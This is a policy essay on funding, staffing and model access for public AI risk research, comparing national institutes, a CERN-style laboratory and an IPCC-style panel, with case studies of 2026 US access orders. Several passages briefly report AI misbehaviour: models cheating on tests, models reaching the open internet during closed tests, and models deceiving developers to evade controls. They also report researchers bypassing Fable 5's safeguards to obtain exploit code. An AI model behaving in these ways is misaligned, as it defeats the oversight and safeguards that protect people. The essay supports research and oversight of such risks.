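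A rule of thumb in machine learning gives a rough comparison of the computing needed to train a model and to test it. If a model has N active parameters (the values set in training that it uses on a given piece of text), training it on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Running the model takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a test that uses T tokens takes about 2NT. The test therefore needs about T/(3D) times as many operations as the training, whatever the size of the model.

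Under SB 53, a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a model has a trillion active parameters and sits exactly at that threshold. The formula implies that it trained on about 17 trillion tokens. If an institute gives it 10,000 attempts at various tasks, each using 100,000 tokens, the evaluation uses a billion tokens and needs one fifty-thousandth of the operations that went into training.

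The NAIRR pilot's 5,000 chips would need about two years to train this model at 40 per cent of their top speed. Chips work less efficiently when a model is writing text, but even at 10 per cent of top speed they would finish the evaluation in an hour and a half. Assuming a chip costs three dollars an hour to rent, training would cost about 280 million dollars and the evaluation about 22,000. *What Is CalCompute?*, another page from the California coalition, puts the cost of training a single leading model at 80 to 100 million dollars, so the size of the training estimate is plausible for a model at the threshold.

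Published evaluation costs are in the same range. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents using nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about 40,000 dollars in total, or less than two dollars each. A US state, a university or a small country could afford that.

Evaluations are getting more expensive, however, because agents now work on a task for hours or days. If each attempt in the example used 10 million tokens instead of 100,000, the computing would cost about 2.2 million dollars. An institute that tested ten models this way would need 22 million dollars, more than twice what Congress allowed the US testing centre for the whole of 2024. Developers may also charge outsiders more for using a model than the chips cost. A poorly funded institute might therefore be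 unable to afford the most realistic tests, although UK AISI or Empire AI could still pay for them.

Some research costs have little to do with computing power. A study of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory needs volunteers, supervisors and perhaps a real laboratory. Someone must also write the tasks and read enough of the transcripts to see whether the model solved each task or found a way round it. A bigger body does not reduce these costs, except by spreading the cost of writing a test over more users.

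Researchers need training-scale computing to study why a model behaves as it does. To learn whether a particular way of rewarding models in training causes the cheating that UK AISI found, they would ideally train two models that differ only in the reward and compare them. At the size in the example, the pair would cost more than 550 million dollars. Researchers would also need training-scale computing to study what a model learns from different training data, or how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger. Few countries would pay for a series of such experiments on their own, so the case for pooling money is strong for this kind of research.

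Researchers can approach these questions more cheaply by training a smaller model. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs a hundredth of the computing power. The pilot's chips could train one in about eight days, for some 2.8 million dollars. Researchers can also take an existing open-weight model and train it a little further. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, however, since some kinds of behaviour may appear only in models capable enough to attempt them. A national institute can therefore do much of this research but must leave some questions open, and the largest experiments may be possible only inside the companies.

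Frazier's point that national facilities would leave poorer countries dependent on the goodwill of rich ones is harder to answer. He expects any national facility to favour its own researchers, and NAIRR would serve only users based in the United States or affiliated with American organisations. Testing costs are low enough that a ministry that cannot build a computing centre can rent one for a few days, but it still needs staff who know how to use it. An international fund could pay for the rental and the staff without owning a laboratory.

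### Recruitment

When a large evaluation costs 22,000 dollars in computing, salaries are the bigger expense. As a rough guide to what a specialist costs a US state, California's technology department requested 408,000 dollars in the first year and 286,000 in the second for its part in a project on AI and cybersecurity, with one temporary post, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's agenda for 23 April 2026. At the lower figure, fifty posts would cost about 14 million dollars a year, which California and most rich countries could afford.

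California requested a single post in its technology department for its duties under SB 53. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the department must assess the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to the state, follow federal and international standards, consult researchers and companies, and report to the legislature every year. The new manager would run this work and deal with three other parts of the state government. One more manager will not do much to change the state government's limited capacity to audit AI systems, which Wiener had already admitted in 2023, as Frazier notes.

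Governments at every level struggle to compete with AI companies on pay. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. The maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale that year was about $195,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than either. An international body could offer higher salaries if its members allowed it, but the United Nations sets professional pay by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, in practice that of the United States. UN staff usually pay no national income tax, but this is hardly enough to compete with a company that offers shares.

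Hiring is also slow. The April agenda describes a plan to hire a team of five to buy technology for California. The department would prepare the recruitment in July 2026, finish hiring by January 2027 and have the team working at full capacity in April. That is nine months to fill posts that already existed. Open-weight models now catch up with the cyber abilities of closed ones in less time, so a government that starts hiring when a new danger appears will probably be late. A new international body would take even longer, because it would first have to agree on staff rules, a budget and a location. An existing national institute with some spare capacity could respond sooner.

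International bodies do have an advantage in hiring. Frazier notes that a US executive order limits whom the federal government can hire from abroad. He adds that foreign experts may hesitate to join an institute that serves another country's interests, and that some citizens may also stay away for fear that their work will serve controversial security aims. A body with many member countries could recruit all of these people. A university-based institute in a US state could probably recruit many of them too, because it would be outside the federal civil service.

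No country has all the experts, but the evidence on how widely they are spread is weak. Frazier cites a ranking of countries by the number of AI papers they published between 1997 and 2017, with China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany at the top. The ranking predates modern language models, and a count of papers does not measure how many people can find a hidden flaw in such a model. Researchers who trained in India or France can also work in London or San Francisco, so a national institute that is free to hire foreigners can recruit from much the same pool as an international one.

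Frazier argues that an international body would reduce wasteful competition for AI risk experts by bringing them together in one place. This would happen if the national institutes closed or stopped hiring, but otherwise the new body would compete with them for the same people. If it hired 100 specialists, 60 of them from national institutes that could not replace them, public risk research would gain 40 people, while the institutes, which already have working relations with the developers, would lose 60.

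The body adds new researchers if it hires in countries that have no institute, or attracts researchers from companies who would not work for a single government. Frazier thinks that an initiative with a clear public purpose could attract them. This is plausible, but UK AISI also has such a purpose and has hired from the same companies.

Frazier reports speculation among CERN researchers that Europe had attracted so many leading American physicists that more of them worked in Europe than European physicists worked in the United States. This was a success for CERN, but a government with a national institute to staff might see it as a reason not to join an international AI research body. Fixed-term secondments would lower the risk of losing staff, since the institutes would get their people back with what they had learned. But secondments would not increase the total number of experts. Governments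 would have to train more people to do that, and Frazier notes that companies have been hiring away the professors who would teach them.

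## A shared international laboratory on the model of CERN

Countries that would not pay for the largest training experiments alone could share the cost, as European countries have done for particle physics at CERN since the 1950s. Researchers, politicians and at least one head of an AI company have called for a "CERN for AI". Frazier doubts that a copy of CERN would work for AI, but he wants any international body to borrow some of its rules.

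### How CERN pools resources

Twelve countries founded CERN under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The treaty limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" on high-energy particles, and to cooperation in that field. CERN may do no military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules prevent many possible disputes, because members need not fear that their money will pay for a neighbour's weapons, and they can use results that their own physicists had no part in producing.

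Each CERN member's dues depend on its average national income over the latest three years with available figures. For 2026, CERN lists dues of 1.23 billion Swiss francs from 25 members, ranging from 252 million for Germany to about 2 million for Estonia. A country that joins late must also pay towards existing machines and buildings, which lowers the other members' bills. This reduces the temptation to delay joining until others have paid, though a country that never joins can still read the results for free.

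Under the treaty, a member that owes more than two years' dues loses its vote, but the Council, CERN's governing body, can restore it if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control. According to Frazier, some governments pay their dues from the foreign policy budget, which legislators are less likely to cut. Members also accept that CERN might not spend their money in their own country.

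Every member has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. Frazier thinks this rule encourages collective decisions and recommends it for AI. But large contributors have extra influence earlier, in the Finance Committee. The committee had to recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) before the Council considered it, which required a majority of members who together paid at least 51 per cent of all dues. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay 58 per cent, so under that rule the four could block a recommendation that the other 21 supported.

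Scientists have less control over CERN than Frazier's phrase "separation of science and state" implies. CERN's *Our Governance* explains that each member sends two delegates to the Council, one to represent its government and one to represent its scientific interests. A committee of scientists, chosen for their eminence regardless of nationality, judges the merit of proposed research. The Finance Committee consists of representatives of national administrations, although Frazier believes it is chosen in the same way as the scientific committee. The staff do have strong protection, since the treaty forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.

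Frazier also attributes CERN's success to members that closed their national physics laboratories and moved the money and people to Geneva. The treaty required CERN to cooperate with national laboratories and avoid repeating their work, but it did not require members to close them. By Frazier's own account, several founding members shut down their machines only later, as CERN proved superior. Germany's DESY laboratory in Hamburg ran its own collider until 2007. Governments could therefore found CERN without first giving up their national projects.

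### Brookhaven and the Super Collider

Frazier uses the United States as an example of what happens when a country works alone. In the early 1980s, physicists wanted to expand Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to compete with CERN. In a 1982 editorial, the *New York Times* objected that the expansion would cost too much to build and run, take too long, and need more political support than the physicists could win. The newspaper advised the country to put more into its work with CERN instead, and the expansion plan stalled in Congress.

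The House of Representatives voted against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1992. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about two billion dollars. Opponents argued that the money would do more good if spent on urgent problems.

Frazier concludes that a large economy and a leading place in world politics "cannot guarantee the success" of such projects. That is true, but one legislature's choice to stop a project does not show that a country cannot fund big science alone. Frazier exaggerates when he writes that American rivals to CERN "never got past the ideation phase". Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider from the mid-1980s until CERN overtook it in 2009.

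The lower price of CERN's rival machine is also weak evidence for international bodies. CERN built it cheaply partly by reusing a tunnel dug for an earlier collider. Decades of steady funding had made that tunnel possible, and a new AI laboratory would have no such history.

The American cases do support the narrower claim that an international project is more stable. One vote in Congress can end a national project, whereas CERN could survive the loss of even its largest member, which pays a fifth of the dues. But CERN's treaty does not guarantee money for new machines. In May 2026 the Council asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on a larger accelerator, and according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), CERN must still find political support and funding for it. AI laboratories replace their equipment much more often than physicists replace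 colliders, so an AI body would face such decisions every few years.

### What the proposals would build

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It describes an institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose models, develop applications for them and work on hardware. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and designs that come with mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

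*CERN for AI*, the think tank's 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that the plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That total is roughly eight times the dues CERN collects over the same period. If members split the whole cost in the same proportions as CERN's current dues, Germany would owe more than €2 billion a year, although the plan also counts on money from the EU budget, companies and licences.

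Some of the foundational research would count as AI risk research, because interpretability can help explain why a model does harm. A quarter of such a budget would be far more than any national testing institute has. But the institution would mainly develop models, and somebody else would have to test them. Under the plan, a board of independent experts would advise on releases and audit the safety rules. Outside testers would still be useful, because the member governments would both appoint that board and own the laboratory.

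Hoos and Irgens, two leaders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want something closer to CERN itself. Their paper, *The European Commission is playing with words*, calls for one publicly funded research centre, which EU members and like-minded countries would set up by treaty to end Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It gives no cost. Hoos and Irgens complain that the European Commission has applied the CERN label to a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants, neither of which has CERN's independence or its treaty. CERN and its sister laboratories have also offered their experience as a foundation, but EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) is mainly about using AI to do science.

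All three proposals are for building or using AI, and a laboratory devoted to risk research could be much smaller. CERN's members owe about 1.5 billion dollars in dues for 2026. That would pay for two of the 550-million-dollar training comparisons a year and leave about 400 million for staff and smaller experiments. The laboratory would not need the world's best model, although its findings might not always hold for newer and larger models.

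The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of the idea that would most improve safety, such as a pause and a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It favours a treaty banning the most dangerous uses or developments, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The essay assumes that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, and that more research would help less. If that is right, Frazier's premise that research comes first is also doubtful. But the objection is weaker against a small laboratory, which could produce useful findings without taking over the industry.

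### What would have to carry over to AI

#### A shared aim

CERN's founders were neighbouring countries with similar values, and they agreed on what to study. Frazier doubts that an AI body could find such agreement among a larger and more varied group, which might have to include companies. Its members would have to decide whether to only test the models that developers submit or also work on reducing the risks. He warns that each addition to the mission may make some members less willing to take part.

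Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by starting with a small group of allies. Other countries could join later as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. But the plan's aims include Europe's competitiveness and security, and other governments have little reason to pay for those.

Frazier argues that a group as small as CERN's founders "will not do" for AI because it could not pool enough resources. This seems wrong for a laboratory of CERN's size, since four countries already provide more than half of CERN's money. But a small group would have more trouble persuading outsiders to trust its findings. It might also lack influence over the companies whose models it wanted to study, especially if the United States stayed out.

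#### National projects

Frazier gives several examples of governments that want to lead in AI rather than share it. South Korea aimed to be one of the top three AI powers by 2027, and President Macron of France pledged 500 million euros to create AI "champions". The United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China and has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to help. Even close allies find it hard to work together, since American law bars Japanese nationals from sensitive research sponsored by the US government.

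These examples are good evidence that the leading countries will not merge their programmes, but weaker evidence against a laboratory that adds to national programmes, as CERN did at first. Petropoulos and colleagues would choose projects that universities and companies are unlikely to take on alone. European countries also have less to give up. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. A shared laboratory is therefore most attractive to countries that are behind and least attractive to the United States and China.

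Company leaders may be more open to the idea than Frazier expected, at least in principle. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on his old "dream" of scientific collaboration as human-level AI drew near. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other big AI company agreed to one, and he answered, "I think so." But the question took for granted that the others would agree, which is the hardest part.

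In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports a CERN for AI but considers its "policy readiness level" low. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and countries. The European blueprint supplies many of the details, but mostly for countries without a leading AI company.

#### Separation from military and commercial work

Particle collisions have little direct use in weapons or products, so CERN's founders gave up little when they excluded military work. Frazier points out that AI is different because defence planners want to use it and governments expect it to bring economic growth. A country may refuse to share data or experts that could help a rival.

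Petropoulos and colleagues respond by dropping most of CERN's restrictions. Companies would be partners from the start, some of the work would be secret, and votes could depend partly on how much each country invested. These changes may make it easier to recruit members, but they also remove the rules that let CERN's members trust one another. Hoos and Irgens would keep the laboratory publicly funded and free of direct control by industry or any one country.

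A risk laboratory could work with companies without giving up its independence. CERN's treaty restricts the purpose of its research but does not ban commercial partners. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to build an AI model for particle physics. They would train it on billions of simulated collisions, and they disclosed no budget.

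CERN's rule on publication would be harder to copy. An AI laboratory that learned how a model could help someone make a toxin should not publish every detail. CERN's treaty also lets members withhold any information whose release they consider contrary to their security interests. In AI, that exception could cover much of what the laboratory most needed to know, including the results of military tests.

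#### One site

A collider is a single machine, so the people who build and run it have to work on site, but Frazier notes that 170 data centres in 36 countries analyse the results of CERN's experiments. AI researchers can use chips in another country remotely, and he counts the fact that their work is scattered as a reason to prefer a panel like the IPCC. He does see a benefit to experts working side by side, where they can challenge one another's ideas.

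The proposals disagree about how physically concentrated the laboratory should be. Hoos and Irgens list CERN's physical concentration among the six reasons for its success. Juijn and colleagues want one centre for researchers and one to five separate computing sites. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a later piece by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests about 200,000 advanced chips in no more than five places. The European Commission's scientific advisers had recommended a "distributed institute for AI" in 2024, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025).

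This is probably the least serious of the obstacles. Training a very large model requires many closely connected chips, but the researchers can work elsewhere, and most tests need far fewer chips. Security is a better reason for having few sites, because each site that stores a secret model is another place someone could steal it from.

### The argument for pooling and the choice of a panel

Pooling data and computing power is central to Frazier's case for an international body, and a laboratory like CERN would do it. But he prefers a panel, whose members would not have to share any chips or unpublished data. He finds a panel more feasible partly because it needs fewer resources. The two million dollars that the United States withdrew from the IPCC in 2017 was nearly half of the IPCC's yearly operating expenses. CERN's dues are several hundred times as large as those expenses.

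*International AI Institutions* treats joint research and scientific consensus-building as separate models with different functions. Frazier's points about scarcity support joint research, but he favors consensus-building because he doubts that countries will cooperate. He may be right about both scarcity and cooperation, in which case an international laboratory would be valuable but governments would not create one, leaving open who should run the experiments.

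Frazier could reply that a panel pools the scarcest resource, the attention of experts. He writes that the IPCC depends on their willingness to "consolidate their attention". This is a real benefit, but the experts contribute only for a limited time, which they spend reading and writing. Frazier also wants the new body to be "something novel" that draws on both models. He suggests that it invest in technical infrastructure for analysing research, and perhaps in regional research centres. But the more experiments such a body ran, the more it would need the money, data and trust that he expects governments to withhold from a CERN for AI.

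A panel also needs research to assess. Unless universities and national institutes produce enough of it, the panel will depend on companies for most of its evidence about frontier models. Frazier considers national research inadequate, but the international body he thinks governments could actually create would depend on it.

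## Access to unreleased models, company records and secret information

The experiments that a panel would assess require access to models, and a company can keep a frontier model private for as long as it likes. A public body may get access because the company agrees, because a law gives the body a right to it, or because the company is based in the body's country and depends on the goodwill of the government there. In 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading developers, used that position to decide when foreigners could use new models, and British testers did not get early access to at least one of them.

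### What each kind of access permits

Researchers can do some useful work without special access. A system card is a developer's technical report on how it built and tested a model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares the card for those two models by the American company Anthropic with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a comparison can show how much a company discloses and whether outsiders could check those disclosures, but not whether the model is dangerous.

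Researchers who use the public version of a model learn how the product behaves, but they may learn much less about the underlying model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable, the public version, extra safeguards against high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It lifted those safeguards in Mythos, which it offered only to a few trusted partners. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A researcher who asked Fable to attack a practice network might therefore partly be measuring Opus 4.8.

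To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, testers need a version without safeguards. To judge the safeguards, they need the public version as well. If the version without safeguards completes 60 of 100 attack tasks and the public one completes 3, the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded. A tester who has only the public version sees the 3 and cannot tell a weak model from a strong one with good safeguards. This matters because somebody may later get round the safeguards or steal the model.

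Pre-release access lets testers run the same tests while the company can still change or delay the model. Before Fable 5 came out, UK AISI, the US government and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

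Early access has limits. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, points out that developers acknowledge weaknesses in pre-release tests. Many of the tasks are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and the results depend on the software that testers put around the model.

Researchers need a company's internal records to answer some questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that in September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. An outsider who tested the released models would not have discovered these incidents. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much companies use AI to build their next models, because the evidence is mostly in the companies' own logs, staffing records and computing records.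 Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes a letter in which UK AISI warned the prime minister about this use of AI.

Researchers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, retrain it and examine its internal workings without anyone's permission, so a US state or a small country can do this research as freely as the US federal government can. The research can explain a danger well, but it will often come too late to warn of it, because open-weight models lag some months behind the leading closed ones.

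### Voluntary access and the US order of 2 June

UK AISI and the US testing centre both depend on agreements with companies. The US centre made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and had added Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The early agreements covered models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that they did not provide for any public account of the tests.

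On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second voluntary route and put the security agencies in charge of it. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
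2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

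Under the order, none of this can be read as a licensing requirement. The order also puts other countries behind the United States in the queue for access, so a British institute, if it counts as a trusted partner at all, can expect to wait until the American agencies have finished.

Whether the process covers a model depends only on the model's cyber ability. A model that could help somebody grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although the testing centre could still examine it under its own agreements. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met technology companies in August to settle the details, and that the review will apply only to closed models. This excludes the best Chinese models, which are mostly open-weight.

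The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if a large developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the government keeps the final decision.

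Other countries gain little from research done this way. CBS News reported that by 10 September the White House still had not published the testing framework it had completed in August. The American agencies may learn a great deal from their 30 days, but if the tests, the threshold and the results all stay secret, other governments have to find out the same things themselves.

### The export order of 12 June

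Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

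The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker, publicly available models could do the same, and that the method unlocked none of Mythos's special abilities. It had an obvious interest in saying so. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

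The government began relaxing the controls on 26 June, when it allowed selected American organisations, more than 100 according to DW, to receive Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. Foreigners therefore regained access to Fable 5, the protected version, but most were still waiting for Mythos 5, which shows the model's full capabilities.

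The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners worldwide. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggest that it is not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

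The government withdrew the order after 18 days, but it had shown how quickly access can end. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The models were switched off for other users that week, so UK AISI presumably could not have repeated a test either.

An international laboratory would have been in an even worse position. Moving to California would not have exempted it, because the order covered foreigners in the United States. Recruiting from many countries is one of the advantages of an international body, but here it would have left most of the staff without access.

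Other companies also adjusted their releases to the government's wishes. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

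### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing before the launch, but comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Anthropic gave no reason. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants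 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

Even after that, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) instead said that Anthropic imposed its restriction because the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing.

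Anthropic most likely withheld the model because the White House had asked it to. When it launched Mythos 5.1, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. An administration official also told Politico that having American reviewers go first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and none of these accounts gives the date when the request reached Anthropic, so the company may have acted before anyone asked.

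"Ordered" is probably too strong, since the June executive order is voluntary and the government had withdrawn its export letter. But RUSI says of the executive order that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Anthropic had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion, because it had lost its best product for more than two weeks that summer.

By contrast, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, around the time Anthropic was launching Mythos 5.1. Britain therefore still had some early access, though the test would fit a policy of American agencies reviewing models first if they had already finished with Astra.

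On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies concerned. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters covered the report.

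As far as the public record shows, American companies may now share unreleased models with UK AISI, but nothing obliges them to, and the US government could ask them to stop again. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often they do. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 Narayan refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. Anthropic now offers its newest unprotected model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This helps researchers who qualify, but only after the model is released.

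The Next Web collected reactions to the September episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the episode a "worrying precedent". Washington had kept the model from UK AISI, which Brundage said has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

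Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer for testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a company might stop selling there for a while instead, particularly if its own government asked it to.

The episode counts against Cavanaugh and Camilleri's confidence in national institutes, but it does not support Frazier's international body. The United States has a privileged position because the companies are there. Britain lacks that advantage, and an international body would too. A national institute is better placed to get access mainly when the developers are in its own country.

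### What the EU and California can demand

The European Union and California have legal powers that UK AISI lacks. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to companies whether or not they wish to cooperate, but the two laws give public officials different rights.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | No | Yes, for models they offer in the EU | Yes, if they develop frontier models |
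| Tests of the model | Up to 30 days before partners receive it | The AI Office may evaluate it and demand access | None |
| Company records | None required | Documents and other information on request | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments |

In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate models under Article 92. It may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can request access through the company's usual interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American order, whose threshold nobody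 outside government can see.

The EU's powers are weaker before a model is released. The Act does not make companies wait for official approval, and it applies to models that a company puts on the EU market. A developer can delay its European launch or offer its most dangerous version only to American customers. RUSI also reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Legal power can make voluntary cooperation harder, because a fault that might lead to a repair if shown to UK AISI could lead to a fine if shown to the AI Office.

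The experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggests that the EU's size does little by itself to secure access to models. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks and three months after the model's release, and Bloomberg reported that the agency still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Although ENISA represents a market of 27 countries, it got less access than UK AISI had obtained in June by asking. This does not test the AI Act, because the Act's powers belong to the AI Office.

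California's SB 53 entitles the state to records that most researchers never see, though it gives the state no right to test models. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Many of these models are unreleased, so California now has a legal right to some information about unreleased AI that UK AISI can get only with developers' consent.

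However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests would probably not qualify. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised yearly totals and summaries, starting in 2027. Researchers could learn far more if the state let some of them study the original reports in confidence.

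The federal government may soon collect similar material. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

### Secret knowledge about weapons

To judge whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps most people fail at. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret because a list of the hard steps and their solutions would help an attacker. They also keep secret nuclear weapons designs and the software flaws that their intelligence services have found but not disclosed. An institute without this knowledge can test a model with difficult questions from published science, but it may treat answers as dangerous when they would be useless in practice, or overlook one that solves the hardest problem.

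A national institute can get this help from its own government. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, according to a minister in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). An international body has no secrets of its own, so it depends on what its members are willing to share, and each member must assume that the others will see what it shares. US states are not much better placed, since the federal government decides who may see American secrets.

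This advantage is limited to a few kinds of risk. Nobody needs a security clearance to study whether a model cheats on tests, gives bad medical advice or harms teenagers who confide in it. Even for weapons, institutes can share a good deal:

- **Trends.** The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a public analysis of tests that UK AISI has run since November 2023 in areas critical to national security.
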